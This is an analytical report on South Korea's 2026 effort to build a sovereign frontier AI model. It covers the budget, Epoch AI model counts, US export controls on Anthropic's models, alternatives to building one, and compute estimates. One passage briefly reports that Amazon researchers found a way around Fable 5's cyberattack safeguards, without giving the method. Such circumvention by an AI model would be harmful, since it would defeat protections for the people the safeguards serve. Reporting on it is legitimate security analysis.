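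Earlier evidence was more encouraging for countries trying to catch up. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, a few weeks before Mythos was announced. Private AI investment in the United States had been 23 times China's in 2025, though that comparison probably understates Chinese spending, much of which goes through state funds.

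The forecasts Bae had cited on 13 May also raise a timing problem. The government's target of 260,000 GPUs was for 2030. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, most of those chips could come too late to help Korea reach it at about the same time as the leaders. If it arrives in 2030 or later, Korea has time to build but less reason to hurry. The argument is strongest for dates in between, and it supports buying chips early more than it supports any total for 2030. The attempt could also fail, because a country that starts behind in an accelerating race can spend heavily and still fall further back.

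### Eight notable models

Bae said Korean developers had produced eight notable models, a number from Stanford's index, with the resources available. He argued that with bolder investment they could build frontier models as well.

Stanford takes its count from a database kept by Epoch AI, an American research group. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists several ways for a model to qualify as notable, and one is enough:

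- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark, or other convincing evidence that it was the best at a task of real interest
- historical significance
- a decision by Epoch's staff that the model is as notable as the others

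The rule about cost shows most clearly why the count does not measure capability. A model that cost more than $1 million and a fiftieth as much as the most expensive model counts as one entry, just as the most expensive model does. A model can also qualify by performing best at a single task, and Epoch's example is a weather forecasting model. Epoch's *Overview* reserves a separate "frontier" label for models that were among the top ten in training compute when they were released. That label is much closer to what Bae was asking for, although, like the cost rule, it measures the resources put into a model and not how well the model performs.

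Counting notable models is also a poor way to compare individual developers. In 2025, LG AI Research had four, as many as DeepSeek and three fewer than Anthropic, but hardly anyone would conclude that LG was DeepSeek's equal or more than half as capable as Anthropic.

The index listed five Korean models when Stanford published it on 13 April. Ten days later, according to Digital Today, the ministry announced that it had found omissions and asked for further verification, and that Stanford would correct the number to eight. The first version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used the database as it stood on 12 February. The revised version used a copy from 22 April.

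| Country | Models of 2024, in the 2025 index | Models of 2025, first version | Models of 2025, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The correction was legitimate. Epoch acknowledges that less prominent models can take months to enter the database, and the American and Chinese totals rose in the same update. But a ministry that checks the list and writes to Epoch will get its country's models counted sooner.

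The rise from one to eight is harder to interpret because Epoch also keeps adding older models. The 2024 figures come from the previous year's index, which had about 60 models for 2024 across all countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's article *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'*. A chart in the 2026 edition has 98 for the same year. Some of the apparent growth between the two editions, for Korea and for other countries, may therefore come from better coverage.

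Five of the eight models came from the state's competition, as The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* noted. The five teams had presented them on 30 December 2025. If the teams had finished a week later, Korea would have had three models for 2025, but it would still have come third, since no other country outside the top two had more than one.

The count is evidence that several Korean organisations can train a large model from start to finish, which is a narrower claim than Bae's. A country without such teams could not reach the frontier by spending money alone. But training eight models of modest size does not show that any of these organisations could train a very large one, because engineering problems that hardly matter on 500 GPUs can stop a training run on 10,000.

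On 11 August 2026 the ministry announced that Epoch had also listed as notable the new models of all four teams then in the domestic competition, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). One of the four, Motif, was eliminated that month despite its listing.

Bae could have relied more on the other ranking the ministry cited that day, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because it at least scores performance. The ministry said Korea ranked third there too. Stanford's index also contained less welcome findings, which Digital Today had reported in April. Korea's private investment in AI was low compared with that of the leading countries, and more AI specialists were leaving Korea than arriving. Those two weaknesses matter more for building a frontier model than the number of models does.

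### The AI budget and one company's spending

Bae acknowledged that Korea was not investing as much as the leaders. He said the government's entire AI budget was effectively about what a single big American technology company invests.

It was far below that. The budget for 2026 was about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion). For 2025, Meta reported capital spending of about $72 billion, about ten times the Korean budget, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion, nearly thirteen times. Even the 100 trillion won of public and private money that President Lee had promised over five years comes to about $14 billion a year, a fifth of Meta's figure. Bae may have had a smaller company in mind, or only part of a large one's spending, but as a general statement his remark made the gap look much smaller than it was.

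The two kinds of spending also cover different things. A state AI budget has to fund needs such as training for the public and the use of AI in ministries, so only part of it could go to a frontier model. The companies' capital spending includes buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI, and many of their AI chips serve customers instead of training new models. Korea would not need to match Meta's spending to train one good model. In July Bae pointed to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, as proof that a developer could challenge frontier models at low cost.

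But that example weakens the argument Bae made in May, because if a startup can get close to the frontier cheaply, a shortage of money is less of a problem for Korea than he suggested. On 29 May he did not give the most relevant figure, which is the cost of training one competitive model, including the failed experiments along the way.

### Public consensus, and what the ministry had decided

Bae also said that the government was working to build public consensus for entering the frontier race. He needed that consensus politically because a frontier project would take a large amount of public money, might fail, and would bring benefits that most people noticed only indirectly. He said that the government and the private sector had formed a consensus about investing in AI, but companies that hope to receive GPUs or sell services stand to gain from that investment, so their agreement is little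 evidence that taxpayers would support it.

At that point the government was still discussing most of what a frontier model would require. The plans below come from The Investor, Digital Today and The Asia Business Daily. The Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Laying the Groundwork* has the fullest list of the security measures.

| Subject | Announced on 29 May | Still under discussion |
|---|---|---|
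| Models | Results of the second stage of the foundation model project in the second half of 2026 | A frontier model, with no developer, budget or date |
| GPUs | The existing target of 260,000 by 2030; construction of the National AI Computing Center | Private investment beyond 260,000 |
| Korean AI chips | Support for their use in data centres and in large companies' products | How to include them in the state's GPU purchases |
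| AGI | An intention to speed up the work | An additional budget |
| Cybersecurity | An emergency response team in the private sector; a single system for managing flaws and software fixes | Whether to join Project Glasswing |

The AGI entry comes from Kim Kyung-man, head of the ministry's AI policy office, who said that AGI would need GPUs, data and talent on the same scale as frontier models, and that the ministry planned to secure more money for it. Bae named AMD and Intel as possible chip partners besides Nvidia, but he cared more that the state's purchases use what Korean chip companies had achieved.

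The measures in the middle column were mostly things the ministry would have done anyway. By 20 July the government had still not decided how much to invest in a frontier model or how to go about it. Bae told reporters he was drawing up a plan and persuading people inside the government.

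## June and July 2026: loss of access and the two-track proposal

On 2 June 2026, four days after Bae's press conference, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. This gave Korean organisations the access to Mythos that reporters had repeatedly asked Bae about. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) lists the Korean organisations as Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The US government cut off their access ten days after it was granted.

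### The export control of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, for trusted Glasswing members, had fewer. On 12 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

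The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive called the US treasury secretary about it the day before the order. Anthropic replied that the workaround exposed only routine defensive work, and that every weaker model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but about 100 security professionals also asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that models of this class were good at attacks but not uniquely so.

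Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that the White House had earlier asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China, and that Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and denied having any ties there. The Americans were worried about its parent, SK Group, which has large chip and energy interests in China. Accounts differ on how much this contributed to the order. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials began to consider export controls when Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved and was slow to name the extra ones.

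Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate rule on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Using either power was a stretch, because the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the lawsuit did little to help anyone who needed the model that month.

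On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But when the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations and was still discussing access for foreign Glasswing members with the government. The company also promised to let US officials test its most capable future models before release, which gives Washington an earlier say than it had before.

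### Why it strengthened the case in Seoul

Korea lost little in practice. Hong reports that the Korean members had not yet started using Mythos in their work, and Korean users of Fable 5 were no worse off than American users.

The order in which access was restored mattered more. Samsung and SK hynix had invested in Anthropic and make memory that the AI industry can hardly do without, but they had to wait while American organisations got the model back. Anthropic could not help them. On 17 June it opened an office in Seoul and signed an AI safety agreement with the science ministry. The controls lasted almost two more weeks, although Anthropic's head of international business had said at the press briefing that they would probably end within days, according to Digital Today.

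A second American supplier would not have solved the problem either. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This was a request rather than an export control, but a Korean company outside the group still had no access.

Ha Jung-woo, then out of office, wrote on social media that this is what happens when a country becomes dependent on others' AI. The Financial News editorial *Urgent Need to Secure Self-Reliant Capabilities* (2026) made much the same case three days after the order. By the end of the month, the government was seeking access to the newest models without clear results, according to Ko's *US tightens AI export controls* (2026).

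### From press reports to two tracks

On 2 July Korean media reported that the government would spend 5 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) on a frontier model and buy 10,000 GPUs for it, using unexpectedly high tax revenue from chip companies. The science and budget ministries both said nothing had been decided. But a science ministry official said the government was reviewing various options (Kim and Han, 2026, *Government: "Talking about 5 trillion in excess tax revenue is premature"*). One question was whether to stop dividing GPUs among several companies. Under the existing plan, the two winners of the foundation model project were to get 2,000 GPUs each in 2027.

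President Lee took up the subject on 16 July, when the ministry reported to him on its work. He compared relying on Mythos to letting someone else guard one's front gate, since that person might take offence, throw it open and leave. He said Korea should prepare as if access were blocked. Bae told him that each team in the competition was getting 753 B200s and that Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000 GPUs. Lee replied that the state should buy them as quickly as possible. Bae answered that this depended on the budget authorities (Seo, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*).

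Four days later, at a press conference on his first year as minister, Bae set out what he called a two-track strategy. The foundation model project would continue, aiming for models good enough for public services and industry, while the state backed a separate attempt to build a frontier model. The Korea Times quoted Bae as saying that nothing had been decided and that the ministry was trying to persuade other ministries and the budget authorities. Adding a second programme would avoid the choice, under discussion on 2 July, between spreading GPUs over several companies and concentrating them. The two tracks may compete for the few Koreans who can lead such work.

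Bae now specified 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, a newer generation than the B200, and estimated that they would be enough to train a model like Mythos. The chips alone would cost about 3.5 trillion won ($2.4 billion), about a third of the entire AI budget for 2026, and connecting them into a cluster would add to that. Each GPU would cost about 350 million won, three times the average price the state paid in 2025.

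Bae thought it might be wrong to give one company such a large sum as an ordinary grant, because the state would bear part of the cost while the company kept the profits. He suggested, as ZDNet Korea reported, that the state might instead make an equity investment or set up a special purpose company, so that it shared the responsibility. Taxpayers would then own part of any profits, and the state would lose its stake if the model failed. The government did not settle the funding until the autumn.

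### The dependence argument

Bae still wanted better services and cybersecurity, but he now put more weight than he had in May on what other countries might do to Korea. He asked whether Koreans could keep using foreign AI if it suddenly stopped or became 20 or 100 times as expensive. He expected governments to control frontier models ever more tightly, almost like nuclear weapons. He thought China might close its models once it had used them to win enough allies.

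Of these fears, the fear of a cut-off has the most support, since one had just happened. It lasted 18 days, affected only the newest models and ended partly because it also hurt Americans. A control that exempted American users from the start could last much longer, because fewer people in Washington would have a reason to complain.

There was less evidence for the price rise. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) puts this at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. At those rates, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $15. At a hundred times the price, it would cost $1,500, and most customers would look for another model. A supplier can raise prices that far only if customers have no alternative, so this fear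 largely depends on the other fears. A smaller increase is realistic, though. Anthropic planned from the start to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for use, because it was short of capacity.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits models that stay on American servers, where a government can order the owner to cut off access, but not open-weight models, which thousands of people may already have copied. If China closed its future models, Koreans would keep the ones they had downloaded, but these would slowly fall behind newer models.

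To be left without any good foreign model, Korea would have to lose the American models and the new Chinese ones at the same time, and for long enough that old copies stopped being useful. If each loss has a one in five chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 25. But they probably aren't independent, because if frontier AI becomes decisive in war, the American and Chinese governments will both want to restrict access to it for the same reason. The chance of both losses could then be close to one in five. Much of the disagreement over a Korean frontier model is about how likely Korea is to lose both.

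### Negotiated access to American models

The case for negotiating is that it gives Korea the best models soonest, at a small fraction of the cost of building one. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to offer frontier companies something specialised in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. Korea has more to offer than most countries. In CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, Sung-han Kim, a former South Korean national security adviser, argues that the United States lacks the factories to put its AI to full use and needs Korea's chips and manufacturing. He also thinks how widely a country uses AI matters more than a lead of a few months. He proposes a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and semiconductors, co-chaired by the US National Security Council and the Korean presidential office.

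American policy also gives Washington a reason to agree. The Trump administration wanted the world to buy American AI, and critics quoted in *U.S. Export Controls on Mythos Contradict Administration's 'AI Dominance Strategy'* (Kim Minpyo, 2026) argued that the June order undermined this goal.

President Lee pursued this route too. On 24 July he met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia in San Francisco. *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S.* (Choi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Lee the company wanted to work with Korea in many areas and that Korean memory makers had invested heavily in it. Amodei also had a commercial reason to say this, since Korea is a large market for Anthropic's products, and he could promise only what his government allowed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers in allied countries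 had no contractual remedy when they lost access in June.

A useful guarantee would therefore have to come from the US government, which might still set it aside in an emergency. The guarantee might also come with conditions. Chatham House describes full alignment with one superpower as giving up independence in choosing partners in exchange for preferential treatment. That could be expensive for SK Group, which has investments in China.

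### Chinese open-weight models

The Chinese models that Korean industry already uses are the obvious hedge against losing access, since nobody abroad can switch them off. By July they were also very good. On 16 July, the day of Lee's briefing, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot has an interest in promoting its model, but Woodward and Rogoyski report results from a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

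| Test of cyber capability | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component through which the model could run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Attempts, out of ten, in which it completed the whole attack | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3 was still far behind on the hardest tasks, the ones that made Mythos valuable. But Kimi K3 broke into a weakly defended network on its own at least once, so a defender could use it to find many ordinary weaknesses before an attacker did.

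Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a better hedge than people assume, but also more exposed politically. The SK Telecom affair suggests what that political risk is. If the US government treats a parent company's Chinese investments as a reason to withdraw Mythos, it may one day object to Chinese models in Korean banks and ministries. Korea would then have to choose between using Chinese open-weight models and keeping its access to American ones.

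### A model for cybersecurity only

Korea's cheapest option was a security-specialised model, which the ministry had announced in May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'*. Developers would fine-tune an existing Korean foundation model on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. The Korea Times reported that the public sector was to start using it before the end of 2026, and that private companies might follow in late 2026 or early 2027.

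A comparison with Mythos understates this model's advantages. Besides arriving sooner and keeping sensitive data in Korea, it was suited to defending against the most common attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and a modest model can check for those continuously.

The main weakness of the specialised security model was still that Mythos's skill at finding flaws came from general ability, as Bae acknowledged on 20 July. A security model would also not help a factory or hospital that lost its general AI service. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) quotes Bae promising the specialised model as a defence against AI attacks. Analysts told Park that a competitive frontier model would need much more computing power and experience of large-scale training.

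### Pooling with other middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a country or territory that has no frontier developer but has some influence over how others use AI. Even France and Canada count as middle powers, because their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, use too little computing power to qualify as frontier companies.

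The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) finds that such countries could feasibly build competitive frontier models if they pooled chips, talent and data. If five countries each spent the $2.4 billion that Bae wanted for GPUs, the total of about $12 billion would buy 50,000 Vera Rubins. The American think tank Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and thinks scattered national projects in the low billions, which would include Korea's, will change little.

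But the chips would have to be in one place to train one model, and somebody would have to decide where the site would be, who would run it and who could shut it down. If a partner country had a veto, Korea would need its permission too. Companies can combine more easily, as Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha did in the deal described in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026). But these companies sell AI to customers who want an alternative to the big American suppliers, so they gain from the popularity of sovereign AI whether or not they reach the frontier.

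Lee and Bae instead wanted a network of equal partners who would use Korean technology, starting with a multilingual version of the AI for All chatbot. Bae cited Naver's Arabic model for Saudi Arabia and said many countries in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia would rather work with Korea than with either superpower. He was wary of an AI alliance that China had just proposed. Korea's network could bring in customers and text in rare languages, but it would not add many GPUs for a Korean frontier model. Seo reports that Bae thought the open web held too little Mongolian or Tibetan text to build a real service.

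### What is left for a Korean frontier model

Anton Leicht, who writes about middle powers and AI, has set out both sides. *Import Imperatives* recommends combining import deals with different suppliers and home-grown models below the frontier, and warns against building frontier models at all costs. *The Moonshot* accepts that if the frontier is as important and the United States as volatile as recent evidence suggests, a country that wants real sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, and anything else is "sovereignty theatre". It still stresses how hard competing there would be. Woodward and Rogoyski think training at the leaders' pace is beyond countries with little existing capability, but that these countries can control how models run on their own territory and what data the models can access.

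*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a national model as an always-on fallback, while the country keeps buying the best American AI. Korea was already building such a fallback in the foundation model project. The June cut-off is therefore a good argument for the first track but a weaker one for the second. An organisation that could switch to a decent Korean model could tolerate three weeks without Fable 5. Korea would need a frontier model only if both superpowers cut off access for a long time, and it would have to finish the model before that happened.

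A better argument for trying early is that a country that waits until the closure will have no engineers who have ever run a very large training job. Nam reports that on 31 August Ha, back in government, said that controls could return at any time and that Korea had to keep the capability to make frontier models. An attempt that ended half a year behind the leaders could still preserve that capability, although this is a more modest aim than matching Mythos.

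Even a successful Korean model would run on Nvidia chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the US Commerce Department has long used is-informed letters to restrict chip exports to China. The kind of letter that cut off access to Mythos could therefore also stop a shipment of GPUs. In San Francisco, Lee told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that deliveries to Korea were going smoothly. Huang, whose company profits when countries train their own models, praised Korea's plans and announced a joint research institute with KAIST.

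Dependence on chips is still less dangerous than dependence on a service. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to Korea, those already in Korean data centres would keep working, as would any models running on them. But Korea could not easily train its next model, and it would need replacement GPUs within a few years. This is why Bae wanted Korean AI chips as part of a complete domestic system. Until Korean chips are good enough for training at this scale, Korea's main protection is that Nvidia needs Korean memory.

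## What 10,000 GPUs, a trillion tokens and more researchers would buy

About six weeks after Bae asked for the money in July, the cabinet approved a 2027 budget proposal that included it. Seo (2026) lists the items in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*: 3.85 trillion won (about $2.6 billion) for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, and 25 billion won for a programme for frontier talent in generative AI. Parliament still had to pass the proposal, but its figures are specific enough to compare with what it takes to train a model.

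### How much computing power

A cluster's training compute is the number of GPUs, times the peak speed of each GPU, times the share of that peak it achieves in practice, times the length of the run in seconds.

A GPU's peak speed is higher when it works with numbers that take up fewer bits. Nvidia's headline figure for a Rubin GPU is 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that is for running a finished model with 4-bit numbers. For training with 8-bit numbers, Nvidia rates the Rubin at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ and the B200 at 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which makes the Rubin about four times as fast. Comparing the Rubin's headline figure with the B200's 8-bit figure would wrongly give a factor of eleven.

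The share of peak is harder to know in advance, but two Korean teams have published enough to work it out. SK Telecom planned on about 70 days with 512 B200s for its second competition model, and trained 33 billion active parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ per second from each GPU. Upstage's 7,200 tokens per second per B200 on its first model gives the same rate. That is about 12 percent of the B200's 8-bit peak. The share is low partly because GPUs in a cluster spend a lot of time waiting for each other and the rule leaves out some of the arithmetic. The teams may also have done part of the work in 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is half as high.

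Each team in the competition had up to about 750 B200s in July. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that many would deliver 750 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.12 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same sum for 10,000 Rubin GPUs gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is 52 times as much and above the 10²⁶ at which Korean law imposes extra safety duties. These are rough estimates, not official figures, and they move a good deal with the assumptions:

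| Assumptions for a 90-day run | 750 B200s | 10,000 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 12 percent of peak | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, 25 percent of peak | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit numbers, 23 percent of peak | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, 12 percent, half the GPUs busy with other work | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |

The third row matters most for Korea. Nvidia improved the Rubin mainly at low precision, and at 16 bits it is less than twice as fast as a B200. A team that can't get 8-bit training to work reliably would lose more than half of the computing power the government paid for.

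The word "GPU" is also ambiguous. A Rubin GPU is a package containing two large chips, and Nvidia combines two packages with a Vera processor to make what it calls a superchip. Nvidia first named its rack of 72 packages NVL144, after the number of chips, and later renamed it NVL72. Officials spoke only of 10,000 units. They probably meant packages, because the state counts its B200s that way, at eight to a server, and a B200 also contains two chips. If they meant superchips, the compute would double.

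The GPUs cost 385 million won each (about $264,000), about three and a half times the average price the state paid in 2025, and are roughly four and a half times as fast as the average GPU it bought that year. Bae's July estimate was about a tenth lower. Jeong (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "베라루빈 1만장 추가 확보 총력"*, expected platform and cluster costs to bring the total to nearly 4 trillion won, so the 3.85 trillion won figure may include some of those costs.

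### What size of model that allows

The rule of six also implies that 750 B200s could train a model with A.X K2's 33 billion active parameters on about 16 trillion tokens in 90 days. That is nearly all of the 16.2 trillion tokens SK Telecom had collected. It trained on half of them because it lacked the GPUs and the time for the rest.

With 10,000 Rubins, a developer would instead run short of data. It could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 270 trillion tokens in 90 days, well over ten times what SK Telecom or Upstage has collected. To use all that compute on 20 trillion tokens, the model would need about 1.4 trillion active parameters, and hardly anyone could afford to run it for customers. It would make more sense to train a smaller model in a few weeks and use the remaining time for other work.

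Much of that other work is testing designs and data mixtures on small models before committing to a large one, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares several developers, including MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with far less money than the American leaders.

Reinforcement learning also uses part of the compute. In this stage the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to write each token, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training step, for a total of ten operations per active parameter per token instead of six. The stage takes more GPU time than this count suggests, because the model writes tokens one at a time,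 which leaves much of each GPU idle.

Serving users also takes GPUs. The ministry expects the 250 billion won for AI for All to rent about 2,000 B200s, which an official told Seo would be enough to serve 10 million people a day. If that estimate assumes a model about the size of A.X K2, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need three times as much arithmetic per token. Serving 10 million people a day would then take about 1,600 Rubins, a sixth of the planned cluster.

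### Compared with the leaders' clusters

The frontier AI project's 10,000 Rubin GPUs would give Korea roughly as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in summer 2024. Epoch AI measures data centres in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia GPU. At 8-bit precision a Rubin is worth nearly nine H100s, so Korea's 10,000 would count as about 88,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Papillion site was the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Elon Musk's Colossus 1 overtook it a few weeks later with 100,000.

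The record has since doubled every seven months. It stood at 300,000 in June 2025 and, on that trend, would reach about 1.6 million by November 2026, 18 times the size of the planned Korean cluster. By the end of 2027 it would be more than 60 times the size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego's average demand.

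This comparison is a little unfair to Korea, since no company uses a whole site of that size to train one model all year. Still, it makes it hard to rely on Bae's estimate that 10,000 Rubins could train a model like Mythos. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Mythos, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate. That many Rubins might well be enough to train a model like Mythos Preview, from April 2026, but not one like whatever Anthropic is selling by the time the Korean model is ready.

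### Kimi K3 and the cheaper route

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that a developer with less money can get close. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion are active for each token, according to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), because the router picks only 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 announcement (2026) has results for 35 or so tests, and these six give a fair idea of the whole:

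| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, as a rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

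Moonshot chose the tests and ran many of them itself, but it acknowledged that K3 trails the two American models overall and that users will notice the gap. The British and American government testers found a much bigger gap in exploiting browser flaws. That is awkward for Bae, because Mythos's skill at this kind of task first alarmed Seoul.

K3's size may also matter less than one would think. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists the scores of mostly Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. K3 leads with 157.4, but GLM-5.3 has 155.6, and Qwen 3.8 27B has 149.4 with about a hundredth of K3's parameters. Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model from early 2026, has only 148.0. A Korean team could probably score close to K3 with a much smaller model, although the last few points may be what customers mean by "frontier".

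Nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 cost to train. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that the company disclosed neither the number and type of its GPUs nor the tokens and GPU hours of the main training run, and guesses that it had several thousand chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before the B200. A model's price mostly reflects what it costs to run and what the market will pay, so K3's low price is weak evidence of a low training cost, though people tend to infer one from it. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, under a third of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3 was not priced as a discount substitute, unlike R1, the Chinese model that shook stock markets in January 2025.

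K3's training compute can at least be estimated as a range. Its predecessor, K2, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what 750 B200s deliver in 90 days, so by mid-2026 each Korean team had enough GPUs to repeat Moonshot's main training run from a year earlier. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, it took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it was also trained on about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images, as K2.5 was, it took about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

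| Pre-training a model like K3 | With K2's token count | With twice as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time on 750 B200s | about 9 months | about 18 months |
| Time on 10,000 Rubin GPUs | 5 days | 11 days |

So Bae was right that the teams had too little computing power for a model of this class, and the 10,000 Rubins would be ample. If the GPUs last four years, the whole cluster depreciates by about 2.6 billion won a day. The longer run in the table would therefore cost 28 billion won (about $19 million) before electricity, the kind of figure that can make frontier models sound cheap.

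They leave out nearly everything that made the run possible. K3 followed months of work on its architecture, which Moonshot's chief executive had presented in March, as DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reported. Moonshot also had to pay to train the earlier models K2 and K2.5. K3 borrowed several designs from DeepSeek, including its method of compressing attention, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so DeepSeek had paid for some of the research.

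After the main run, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine separate teacher models, then merged their skills into one model. It created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers in which the model could work, for training and evaluation. If the model wrote 50,000 tokens in each, at ten operations per active parameter per token, that would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as all of K2's pre-training. When K3 came out, so many people signed up that Moonshot ran short of computing power and suspended new subscriptions.

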